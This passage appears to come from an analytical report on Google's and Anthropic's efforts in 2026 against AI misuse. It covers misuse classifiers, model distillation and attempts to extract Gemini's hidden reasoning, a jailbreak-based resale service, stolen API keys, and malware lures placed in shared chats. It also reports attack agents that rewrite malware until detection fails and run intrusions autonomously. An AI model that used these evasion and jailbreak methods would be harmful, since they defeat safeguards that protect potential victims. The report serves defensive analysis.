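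Account-level signals also make up for a weak classifier. Suppose Google reviews every account with at least three flags among its last 100 prompts. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless prompts at random, only about 15 in 100,000 legitimate accounts will reach three flags. If a hacker sends 10 malicious prompts among 90 harmless ones, and the classifier has only a 50 percent chance of catching each malicious one, the hacker's account will still reach three flags about 95 percent of the time. Pooled accounts like UNC5673's would weaken the rule because each would collect fewer flags.

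In SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Ilia Kolochenko, the chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, argued that guardrails and stricter checks on customers are inexpensive and could have prevented the abuse that Google reported. It is doubtful that guardrails could have done so. No reasonable filter would have stopped UNC2970 from asking about salaries, and one strict enough to stop HONESTCUE would also have stopped ordinary programmers. Checks on customers are more promising because they address who is asking. But millions of honest users would have to prove who they are, and hackers can buy or steal accounts that have already passed.

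### The cost to security workers

The three-flag rule depends on false flags falling on honest users at random. In practice they fall mostly on people whose work resembles hacking, so the rule would almost never send ordinary users for review but would send nearly every busy security worker. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless security requests. A security worker who sends 100 such requests would get about seven false flags and, if the errors were independent, would have about a 97 percent chance of reaching the three that trigger a review.

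Kramár and colleagues write that "occasionally classifying hard negatives as malicious is acceptable", where hard negatives are harmless security requests that resemble attacks. In their overall score, an error on such a request counts one twenty-fifth as much as an error on an ordinary one. The prompts they used to set the threshold contained no harmless security requests, which appeared only in the training data and the final test. Tolerating these errors is defensible for a product most of whose users never ask about security, but the burden falls on people who defend networks.

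That burden may be heavier for defenders than for attackers. A hacking group that meets a refusal can try another company's model, while a security engineer at a hospital may be allowed to use only one. If Gemini declines to explain a piece of malware during an attack, the engineer loses valuable time. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, says its members must weigh their models' benefits to defenders, since many cyber capabilities serve both attack and defense.

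Better classifiers can reduce the conflict. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5 percent of a set of difficult but harmless sessions, and it caught 93.1 percent of the harmful pieces in their test. A language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent under the same limit. The probe scores a conversation as it unfolds, so if a user makes a harmful request and the model gives a harmless reply, the score should fall and let the reply through. These results are not directly comparable with DeepMind's because the test data differ. A 5 percent limit also still allows the probe to flag one in 20 legitimate sessions of the kind that security workers have every day.

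Google also relaxes the safeguards for defenders it has vetted, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. An established security company can probably pass this vetting more easily than a student or a volunteer open-source maintainer, and those users still depend on how well the ordinary classifiers tell them apart from hackers.

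## How Google counters model copying, stolen access and malicious shared chats

People can also abuse Gemini without asking it for anything harmful. A company can collect its answers to train a competing model, a criminal can run it on someone else's account, and a fraudster can lure victims with a public link to a Gemini chat. Improving Gemini's refusals does little to stop these abuses, so Google relies on other measures.

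### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model on answers from a more capable "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many questions, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to give the remaining ones when it receives the same questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes one example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

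A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the ones the developer wants. The standard loss for distillation has two parts:

loss = (1 − a) × CE(correct token, student) + a × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

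CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct token. It is small when the student is both confident and right. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the two models across all possible tokens:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ tᵢ × ln(tᵢ / sᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and sᵢ is the student's. The sum is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. The developer sets a between 0 and 1 to decide how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the correct answers.

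Suppose both models complete "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 2 percent, while the student gives them 50, 40 and 10 percent. The divergence is about 0.37. If training moves the student to 80, 15 and 5 percent, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The student has learned the right answer and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

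The temperature T flattens both models' probabilities before the comparison. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 90, 8 and 2 percent into about 69, 21 and 10 percent, so the student learns more from the less likely answers. Flattening also weakens the training signal, and the factor T² compensates for this.

Someone who copies Gemini through its API mostly receives text, without the full list of probabilities. The copier can still train a student by treating every token in Gemini's answer as correct and using only the first part of the loss. Over many answers, Gemini will write "Canberra" about 90 percent of the time and "Sydney" about 8 percent, so a student that reproduces these frequencies has learned the probabilities too. This takes more answers than copying the probabilities directly, which helps explain why copying campaigns are so large.

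Google Cloud offers customers tools for distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group objects only to distilling Gemini without permission, which breaks Google's terms of service and lets a competitor develop a model faster and much more cheaply.

### The attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning

Gemini writes out its reasoning at length before it answers a hard question, and users normally see only a summary. The full reasoning is more useful to someone training a student model to imitate Gemini. If the answer to a math problem is 42, the answer alone gives the student one or two tokens to learn from, while the full reasoning may give it thousands, including the steps that led to 42.

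Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's full, hidden reasoning. The copiers told Gemini to think in the main language of the user's message. GTIG does not explain how this was supposed to expose the reasoning. Based on the breadth of the questions, it concluded that the copiers probably wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

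Google's systems recognized the campaign in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", which GTIG says protected the reasoning. GTIG does not say how many prompts Gemini had answered by then. The copiers may have kept those answers, which are useful for training even without the reasoning behind them.

The copiers were companies and researchers, not the state-backed groups that GTIG tracks. Analysts can connect a hacking group to servers from its earlier break-ins, but they have no such record for a company that has never hacked anyone. This makes the copiers harder to recognize, so Google has to rely more on how their accounts behave.

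### Detecting copiers and spoiling the copy

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) advises AI companies to look for suspicious activity: new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

Copiers can hide some of this by spreading the work across many accounts. Toner (2026) told the US Senate about campaigns in which three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes to Alibaba a later, less discreet campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.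 Few people could type the roughly 860 exchanges a day that each account averaged. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Google has faced campaigns on a similar scale. Mitchell reported in September 2026 that they covered text, images, audio and video, and that some had exceeded 100 million prompts. That is a thousand times the size of the campaign in the February report. Morris adds in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that the campaigns used thousands of compromised or fraudulent accounts.

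Detection works worst against copiers who never question the model themselves. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from the intermediaries those people had used to reach the model. Because the users were asking real questions, neither the volume nor the wording would reveal that someone plans to train a model on the answers, so an AI company can only go after the intermediary.

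Summarizing the reasoning protects Gemini even when detection fails, because the copier never receives the most valuable text. However, honest users cannot check the full reasoning either, and the protection works only if the model never reveals it. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful ones to launch a larger campaign.

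Google's remaining technical defense is to make the copy worse. GTIG mentions real-time measures that "can degrade student model performance" but doesn't describe them. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and Google may do something similar. This could work because the loss function moves the student toward whatever answers its developer collects. If those answers contain mistakes or leave out useful steps, the student learns to do the same. The copier may also pay for months of training before noticing the problem.

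However, copiers can check the answers they receive. The agencies say that Chinese companies already use quality tests to detect such countermeasures. It is fairly easy to run code or verify a calculation, but much harder to notice that an essay is slightly less well argued than it should be. Altered answers are therefore likely to work better in subjects without a clear right answer.

These measures are also risky for honest customers. If Google mistook a customer for a copier, the customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would be less likely to complain than after a refusal. GTIG does not say how sure Google must be before it uses these measures, or how much worse they make a student model.

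The best public evidence that safeguards can hinder model copying comes from Anthropic. The Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, which has stronger cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other models. Zhipu gave up on Fable after the safeguards degraded its results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

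Copied models could also help hackers. GTIG warns that someone could reproduce a coding model's abilities "in an environment without guardrails". In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained on copied conversations could gain dangerous cybersecurity abilities even when those conversations contained little about the subject, and Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Google cannot screen a hacker's use of such a model with its classifiers or stop it by disabling a Google account.

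### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used versions of Gemini 2.5. They also say distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy.

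China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technical method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique at a meeting with US officials in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

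The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful. But the agencies object to companies that collect answers against the provider's terms and use intermediaries to conceal it. Xinhua's account of the ministry's reply does not address that charge. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and breaking a provider's terms is not necessarily theft of intellectual property. Google's threat of legal action may therefore have little effect on a copier in China that used false names.

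The agencies have stronger evidence that these companies copied models than that copying is the core of their work. They infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies collected but not how much this improved their models. Some details are also puzzling. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out, so it can only have helped with later versions.

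A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Xanthorox and the models behind it

People who copy models and ordinary criminals both need access to commercial models, and some criminals sell that access under another name. The sellers of Xanthorox promised a "self-hosted" model, running on their own computers, where no AI company could monitor or block it.

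Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that Xanthorox's makers had combined four open-source programs, including a chat interface and the hacking toolkit Hexstrike. They connected these to several commercial AI products through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. When a customer typed a request into Xanthorox, a commercial model such as Gemini produced the answer, and Xanthorox passed it back. GTIG says the service relied on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

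This allowed Google to intervene. Its Trust and Safety team disabled all the accounts it had identified and the associated projects in AI Studio, the Google website where developers try out Gemini and create API keys. Disabling a service's accounts can cut off Gemini for all its customers at once, including people Google could never have identified. The customers also had less privacy than they had paid for, since their requests went to the companies they wanted to avoid.

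Xanthorox used several models, so its makers could keep selling it without Gemini. They could also try to reconnect through accounts that Google had missed. GTIG does not say how many customers Xanthorox had or whether it stayed in business. Even so, the case supports GTIG's view that criminals struggle to build their own models. As long as they depend on commercial models, AI companies can cut off their access.

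### The trade in stolen keys and cloud accounts

A service like Xanthorox needs API keys, and stolen ones are attractive because someone else pays for their use. Thieves often get them from programs that store keys for several AI services in one place. Google Threat Intelligence Group names two such programs, One API and New API, which are popular with people in countries that censor the internet. Attackers regularly break into poorly secured installations and steal the keys.

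Some malware now also searches programmers' computers for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which may contain keys in readable text, according to Mitchell. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes UNC6780, a criminal group that plants malware in popular open-source software, collects login details for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. GTIG also found a server from which criminals managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Software on the server sorted the secrets and checked whether they still worked.

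Techzine reported on Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a criminal campaign that Pillar Security observed using honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks. The honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The operation scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, tested the access it found and sold it.

A hijacked cloud account can be worth far more than a single key. Companies rent computers and AI models from cloud providers such as Google, and an intruder with enough control over an account can order more of both. In April 2026 an attacker entered one company's cloud account using an access token left exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The attacker switched on AI services, rented powerful graphics processors and applied for permission to rent more, as SiliconANGLE and Mitchell reported.

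Security specialists call this LLMjacking. Muncaster (2026) reported in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had dealt with cases in finance, retail, technology and transportation that year. In some cases the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organizations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Antipov (2026) described in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* how criminals sold "unlimited" AI for $60 while the victim received a bill of almost $1 million. The Russian headline's figure of half a million requests in eight hours is about 17 a second.

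The trade has also become specialized. Some criminals break into accounts, while others run what Mandiant calls "LLM Mixers". A mixer combines access from many stolen accounts and resells it, so customers do not need to handle stolen keys and may never notice when one stops working.

Google said it had disrupted several of the campaigns described in its September 2026 report by disabling accounts and other assets. This is harder with a stolen key than with an account that a criminal opened, because the key belongs to an honest customer. Blocking the key stops the thief but also cuts off any product the customer built on it, while waiting to reach the customer first may let the charges grow by thousands of dollars an hour.

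The customer is often in a better position to stop the theft early. A company that has never used AI at night can treat a surge at 3 a.m. as an alarm, and a spending limit would cap the loss even if nobody is awake. But theft can go unnoticed at a company that has just introduced AI. GTIG's Hultquist told the *Financial Times* that such a company may think a jump in use is normal, according to *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

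Hultquist also warned that stolen access gives attackers an economic advantage because they get computing power for much less than the full price defenders pay. This bears on whether AI will favor defenders, since even if both sides have equally good models, an attacker who runs them on a victim's account can afford to use them more.

### Why black-market prices rose

In September 2026 GTIG reported that underground demand for accounts on Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled that year. Bans and better security could have raised prices by making stolen accounts scarcer, but the higher demand could also explain the increase.

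But the price would also go up if more criminals wanted accounts. Sales figures would help distinguish growing demand from a shortage, because criminals would buy fewer accounts if only supply had shrunk and more if only demand had grown. The press coverage of GTIG's findings includes no sales figures.

Most of the other evidence points to demand. GTIG itself says demand rose, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* links the market's growth to the rising cost of using the best models legally. There is little sign that supply has dried up. Hultquist saw a marked increase in attacks on AI accounts and computing resources during the year, and thieves now have malware made to collect the keys.

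Bans probably also raise the price of stolen accounts. According to 龙, some sellers promise a free replacement if an AI company closes the account. If half of all stolen accounts, including replacements, were closed before the buyer's month ended, a seller would need an average of two accounts per customer. That alone could double the price, even with no new customers. The real closure rate is unknown, but sellers would have little reason to advertise replacements if buyers did not worry about bans.

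The average price may also have risen because sellers offered more premium accounts and fewer basic ones, even if no type of account became more expensive.

So the price increase most likely reflects growing demand, with bans adding to the sellers' costs, and is not evidence that access has become hard to get. Okta found discounts of 70 to 90 percent on normal subscription prices, and Hultquist's team found discounts of up to 97 percent. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so a criminal would pay $6 at the largest discount. Even twice that price would not deter anyone who expects to make money from an attack. The figures also cover several companies' products, so Google's own measures can explain only part of any scarcity.

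### Malicious instructions in shared chats

In December 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw criminals use AI chats to deliver malware to ordinary people. Gemini and similar services let users create a public link to a conversation, and the criminals used these links to publish false computer advice.

The attackers got a chatbot to write a realistic guide to a common task, such as freeing up disk space. As the "solution", they supplied a command that would secretly download malware. They then created a public link to the conversation and used paid advertisements or other methods to lead people to it. A visitor who followed the guide would copy the command into the terminal, a program that runs typed commands, and infect the computer.

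This trick, which security specialists call ClickFix, was already well known, but GTIG had not seen anyone use shared AI chats for it before. The chats make it more convincing because the link leads to a well-known AI company's real website and the advice appears to come from the company's chatbot. Security software may also miss the attack because the user runs the command voluntarily through a normal part of the operating system.

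The criminals used ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, and prepared different versions for Windows and Mac. On Macs, the commands installed variants of ATOMIC, a program that steals browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from the Desktop and Documents folders.

Google's advertising team can reject the ads that bring victims to this campaign's chats, and Safe Browsing, a Google service that warns people about dangerous web pages, can flag the chats. These measures can help even when a chat is on another company's website, such as ChatGPT's, where Google cannot delete it.

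Browsers can block a whole site that exists only to spread malware, but Google can hardly block all of Gemini or ChatGPT, so it has to find each harmful shared chat. A criminal can create a new link in minutes. Google may do better to target the ads that promote these chats, because buying ads takes money and an advertising account that Google can close, though criminals can also spread links by email or on social media.

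Google could also try to prevent Gemini from writing the guides. GTIG says the criminals bypassed safety guardrails to produce them. Gemini could examine any command a user asks it to include, but many legitimate installation guides also tell people to paste in a command that downloads and runs a program, so the command's form is not enough to identify an attack. Google would need to know whether the download address is dangerous, and a new address may have no record yet.

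In February 2026, GTIG said the work with the Ads and Safe Browsing teams was still under way. It did not say how many chats or ads they had blocked, or how many people had already pasted in the command.

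## What is known about the effect of the countermeasures

Google has published far more about how it fights misuse than about how well its measures work. The table lists five figures that would help to judge the measures, each beside the closest information that Google reported in 2026.

| Measure | What it would show | What Google has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | How much misuse Google finds | Individual cases, without a total |
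| Time from first misuse to ban | How much help attackers get before a ban | One group that lost access while still trying to build its tool |
| Return rate | Whether bans last | Repeated appearances by APT42, without a rate |
| Attacks prevented | Whether potential victims benefit | One planned attack that Google "may have prevented" |
| Cost to attackers | Whether misuse has become harder | Black-market prices, which probably rose mainly because of demand |

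The February edition does not give the number of banned accounts, the dates of the bans or the rate at which banned users returned. Press coverage of the September and November editions does not include them either. According to Ynetnews' *Google*, an article on the September edition, Google blocked the accounts and projects behind the malicious activity it had identified. This does not cover any activity that Google missed.

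The total number of banned accounts would be hard to interpret on its own. If Google banned 500 accounts one year and 1,000 the next, misuse might have doubled, or Google might have become twice as good at finding it. To know which, Google would need to know what share of misuse it catches, which another company could help it estimate. Suppose Anthropic gave Google the server and email addresses of 40 hacking groups it had caught on its own, and Google found that 20 of them had also used Gemini. If Google had already caught eight of those 20, its estimated catch rate would be about 40 percent. The true rate would probably be lower, because careless groups are easier for both companies to catch.

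The best evidence on whether bans last comes from APT42, an Iranian group whose accounts Google had disabled by early November 2025. The September 2026 edition, which SiliconANGLE says covers the second quarter, describes APT42 as expanding its use of language models, including Gemini. So the group apparently had access to Gemini at least about five months after the ban. It may have opened new accounts or kept old ones that Google never found, but neither possibility shows how much trouble the ban caused.

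The only attack that Google may have prevented was a plan by criminals to break into many systems at once, using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan. GTIG has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but does not believe the model was Gemini. The disruption came from GTIG's investigative work outside Gemini, so the case is not evidence that bans or refusals work.

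### Google's assessments from February to November

In February 2026 GTIG had seen no breakthrough. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* adds that no state group had used Gemini to automate large parts of an attack the way a Chinese group had used Claude. Hultquist told CyberScoop that some spies might not want such automation if it made their operations easier to detect. He expected AI to help small criminal groups more than state hackers on average.

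By May, GTIG was describing a transition to "industrial-scale" use. It did not quantify this, but some of its examples involve a lot of repetition. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of similar prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them, though GTIG does not name the model it used. GTIG also reports that UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and then asked it for help finding flaws in devices such as internet routers.

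The September edition describes attackers using agents in live operations. In its main example, an attacker whom GTIG suspects of acting for money stole login credentials. The attacker broke into an organization's cloud account and there gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt, agent instructions and text files that served as playbooks. The agents then scanned other organizations' systems for weaknesses and collected credentials, fixing errors and changing IP addresses without waiting for a person. Because they ran in the first organization's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses.

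The attacker planned, built and carried out this campaign in less than six hours, according to ITPro, although the original break-in came earlier. CyberInsider reports that the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. GTIG considered the techniques familiar but the speed new. The coverage does not name the chatbot.

That speed is a problem for any countermeasure that relies on human review. If analysts checked flagged accounts once every 24 hours, a check would fall within a six-hour campaign only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, they would ban the account only after the theft. Automatic blocking could be fast enough, but no person would first confirm that the user was an attacker.

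As late as September, GTIG said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, but in November it reported one. It had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a multi-agent system that studies newly released patches to identify the flaws they fix, then writes and launches exploits for those flaws. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, says the system was connected to several "frontier" models (the most capable ones) and to models running on the operator's own equipment. The coverage does not name any of these models. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the code contained comments in Russian.

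Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponizes Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Reports* quotes GTIG as calling attackers' adoption of such tools a "paradigm shift". This differs greatly from the February verdict, which came nine months earlier.

It is less clear how much of the attack ran by itself. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. But he quotes Google as saying only that the attackers automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which is the break-in. The server also contained scripts for exploring a network and guessing passwords, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them. A comment in the configuration called the system a "pilot", so its operator may still have been testing it.

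The main cases in the four editions involved different models:

| Edition | Case | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February | Research, phishing and coding by seven groups | Gemini |
| May | Exploit for a planned mass attack | Unknown, but GTIG does not believe it was Gemini |
| May | PROMPTSPY, and work by APT27 and UNC2814 | Gemini |
| September | Credential theft in under six hours | Unnamed AI coding chatbot |
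| September | A Chinese group's attempt to build an automated attack tool | Gemini |
| September | UNC6508's work inside hacked cloud accounts | Open-weight models |
| November | exploit_agent | Several unnamed frontier and local models |

None of the three most alarming cases (the planned mass attack, the six-hour theft and exploit_agent) is known to involve Gemini, and in most of the known Gemini cases, the model gave advice or helped write code. Working safeguards could explain this pattern, but attackers may also choose other models because they are cheaper or better at coding. Gemini could also be among the models that Google did not name.

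### What "Stage 5" means

In November Google also placed attackers' use of AI on a staged scale it calls an "LLM maturity timeline". Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that the threat had reached Stage 5, where AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved.

By this definition, neither UNC2970 nor HONESTCUE reaches Stage 5. UNC2970 is known to have used Gemini only for research, and the HONESTCUE malware uses it for only one part of an attack. The six-hour theft seems to qualify, because the agents did the scanning and harvesting, although a person broke in and wrote the instructions.

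The human operator in the definition can be consistent with Google's statement that exploit_agent worked "without a human in the loop". Someone had to set up the server, supply the API keys and decide what kind of software to attack. After that, the system could go from a new patch to a break-in without further human input. Google's phrase describes this repeated work, while anyone who runs the operation seems to qualify as a human operator on the scale.

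As Mancini describes it, the scale records the most advanced use Google has seen, not how many attackers have reached that level or how much damage they do. A single group can raise the level, and banning that group would hardly lower it, because others would know that the method works. Defenders can therefore use a rise to Stage 5 to decide what to prepare for, but it is a poor measure of how well Google's countermeasures work.

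### Why more reported misuse does not prove failure

Google reported more serious misuse in each edition, but this doesn't show that its countermeasures failed, because reported misuse depends on how much Google detects as well as on how much there is. Suppose 100 groups misuse Gemini in one year and Google detects 30 percent of them, so it reports 30. The next year, better safeguards reduce the number of groups to 80, but Google detects 60 percent of them and reports 48. Reported misuse has risen by 60 percent even though actual misuse has fallen by 20 percent.

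Google's detection improved in at least one respect. By late 2025, it was finding more links between prompts and real attacks. But detection is still far from complete. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Hultquist said that for every zero-day GTIG could trace to AI, there were "probably many more". When investigators find only a small part of the activity, a modest improvement in their methods can look like a large increase in attacks.

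The models also became more useful to attackers. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. A group that got the same number of answers past Gemini's safeguards in 2023 and 2025 would have gained much more from them in 2025. Misuse could therefore grow more serious even with better safeguards, if the models improved faster.

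Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the bans and refusals. Google could estimate the effect of a new safeguard by applying it first to a random half of Gemini's accounts and comparing the two halves for a few weeks. The other half would temporarily be without the safeguard, but this happens in any gradual release. The method would work better for refusals than for bans, because a group with accounts in both halves could switch to the ones that still worked.

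These arguments do not show that the countermeasures succeeded either. If reported misuse had fallen in 2026, Google could not have attributed the fall to its countermeasures without ruling out that attackers had become better at hiding or had moved to other models.

### Where blocked attackers go

If attackers blocked on one service move to another, which criminologists call displacement, a company can make its own service safer without protecting anyone. Suppose attackers bring 100 tasks to Gemini and Google blocks 60. If they take 50 of the blocked tasks to other models and complete 40 there, Google would count 60 blocked tasks but would have prevented only 20.

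It is not known how many attackers have moved to other models because of bans. Attackers do have alternatives, since Ynetnews reports that they used Claude, Gemini and the Chinese coding model DeepSeek-Coder. But using several models is not evidence that bans drove anyone away, because legitimate programmers also switch between models, and a group may have used all three from the start.

If a banned group moves to another commercial service, that company can ban it too, so the displacement is at least partly reversible. If the companies share what they know, the group may lose several accounts at once. If the group downloads a model instead, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the group can train it to stop refusing requests.

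UNC6508 ran such a model in its victims' cloud accounts, perhaps for reasons other than fear of a ban. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* points out that the group also gained free computing power. Detection then depended more on the victims' own security controls, which is worse for defenders because a hacked research institute is likely to know less about hackers than Google does.

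Downloadable models have usually been weaker than the best commercial ones, but the UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that open models could match a new frontier model within four to eight months. If that still holds, keeping a group off the best commercial models delays its access to a given ability by a few months but does not prevent it permanently. The delay gives defenders time to use those models first.

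Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly concludes that open-weight models speed up the work of expert hackers but cannot run a completely automated campaign on request. It also describes a single hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with help from two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research learned this from a copy of the hacker's working files. At least one attacker therefore found the commercial models worth the risk of detection. As long as attackers commonly make that choice, bans and refusals can deprive them of useful tools.

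exploit_agent may be a sign of change, since it used local models alongside frontier ones. The published accounts do not show which model did which part of the work. If the local models only sorted files while a frontier model wrote the exploits, cutting off the frontier model would have crippled the system. If the local models could write the exploits too, a ban would only have slowed it down.

### What Anthropic discloses about Claude

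Anthropic's own misuse report, published in September 2026, covers hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and other activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic responded much as Google did. In each case it stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies.

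The report is unusually specific about the harm. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them connected to Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The human operator stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

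Anthropic also disrupted people it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them took over 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 organizations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker started with a single stolen token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

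These figures describe the attacks more than Anthropic's defenses. They still reflect poorly on Anthropic, which stopped the operations but in several cases only after the attackers had stolen a great deal. One figure in the report comes close to measuring how long Anthropic takes to ban an attacker. In that case, an attacker used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, but Anthropic does not say whether it or the key's owner ended this use.

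Anthropic's earlier report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, comes closer to measuring a response. It describes the Chinese operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic says it investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and confirmed successful intrusions at a handful of roughly 30 targets. Anthropic does not say how long the attackers had been active before it noticed them. Google's account of UNC6418 includes neither the number of targets nor the outcome.

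All the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos. This could mean the stronger safeguards on these models work, and it fits Zhipu's decision to give up on copying Fable. But Anthropic released Mythos only in April, so attackers had less time to misuse it than the older models. Attackers may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing. A fair comparison would divide the number of cases by each model's usage and account for how closely Anthropic monitored it.

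Nobody could calculate such rates from the published cases anyway. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren’t typical misuse". GTIG's editions have the same limitation. They show what some attackers could do, but not what the average person misusing Gemini achieved or how often refusals made people give up.

### Companies that assess themselves

Google and Anthropic both decide which of their own cases to publish. Google also has a product to sell, Google AI Threat Defense. On the day of the November edition, it published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents the product together with the shift to autonomous attacks. In promoting this announcement, the company said "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." Hultquist said in the same statement that defenders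 would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind.

Google sells security products, so it gains when customers think attackers are dangerous. It also makes Gemini, so it gains when they think Gemini's safeguards work. A report about dangerous attackers who mostly use other companies' models would serve both interests. The 2026 editions roughly fit that description, though they may also be accurate.

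Only the company that runs a model can see the prompts, refusals and accounts, so outsiders largely cannot assess misuse that never leads to an attack. No outsider could have discovered that UNC795 used Gemini several days a week. But attacks leave evidence outside the company. The security company ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, and OALABS Research had the hacker's own files. ARTEX is one of the automated attack tools that GTIG had seen intruders use. Markovic reports that the FBI said in an alert on November 13 that attackers had used it against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August.

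The FBI's alert makes it hard to dismiss the threat as marketing, but it doesn't confirm that Google's countermeasures work, because the evidence for that is in Gemini's records. Anthropic, like Google, chose what to disclose, but its account of its failures is more credible than a list of successes would be, because it had little to gain by admitting how much attackers stole with Claude's help.

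Privacy and security justify withholding some figures, but not all of them. Attackers would learn almost nothing from a yearly total of banned accounts. How long Google typically takes to ban an account is more sensitive, because attackers could use that figure to replace their accounts just before Google was likely to close them. An outside auditor could check it in confidence and report only whether it had improved.

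## Huntley's claim and the arguments for it

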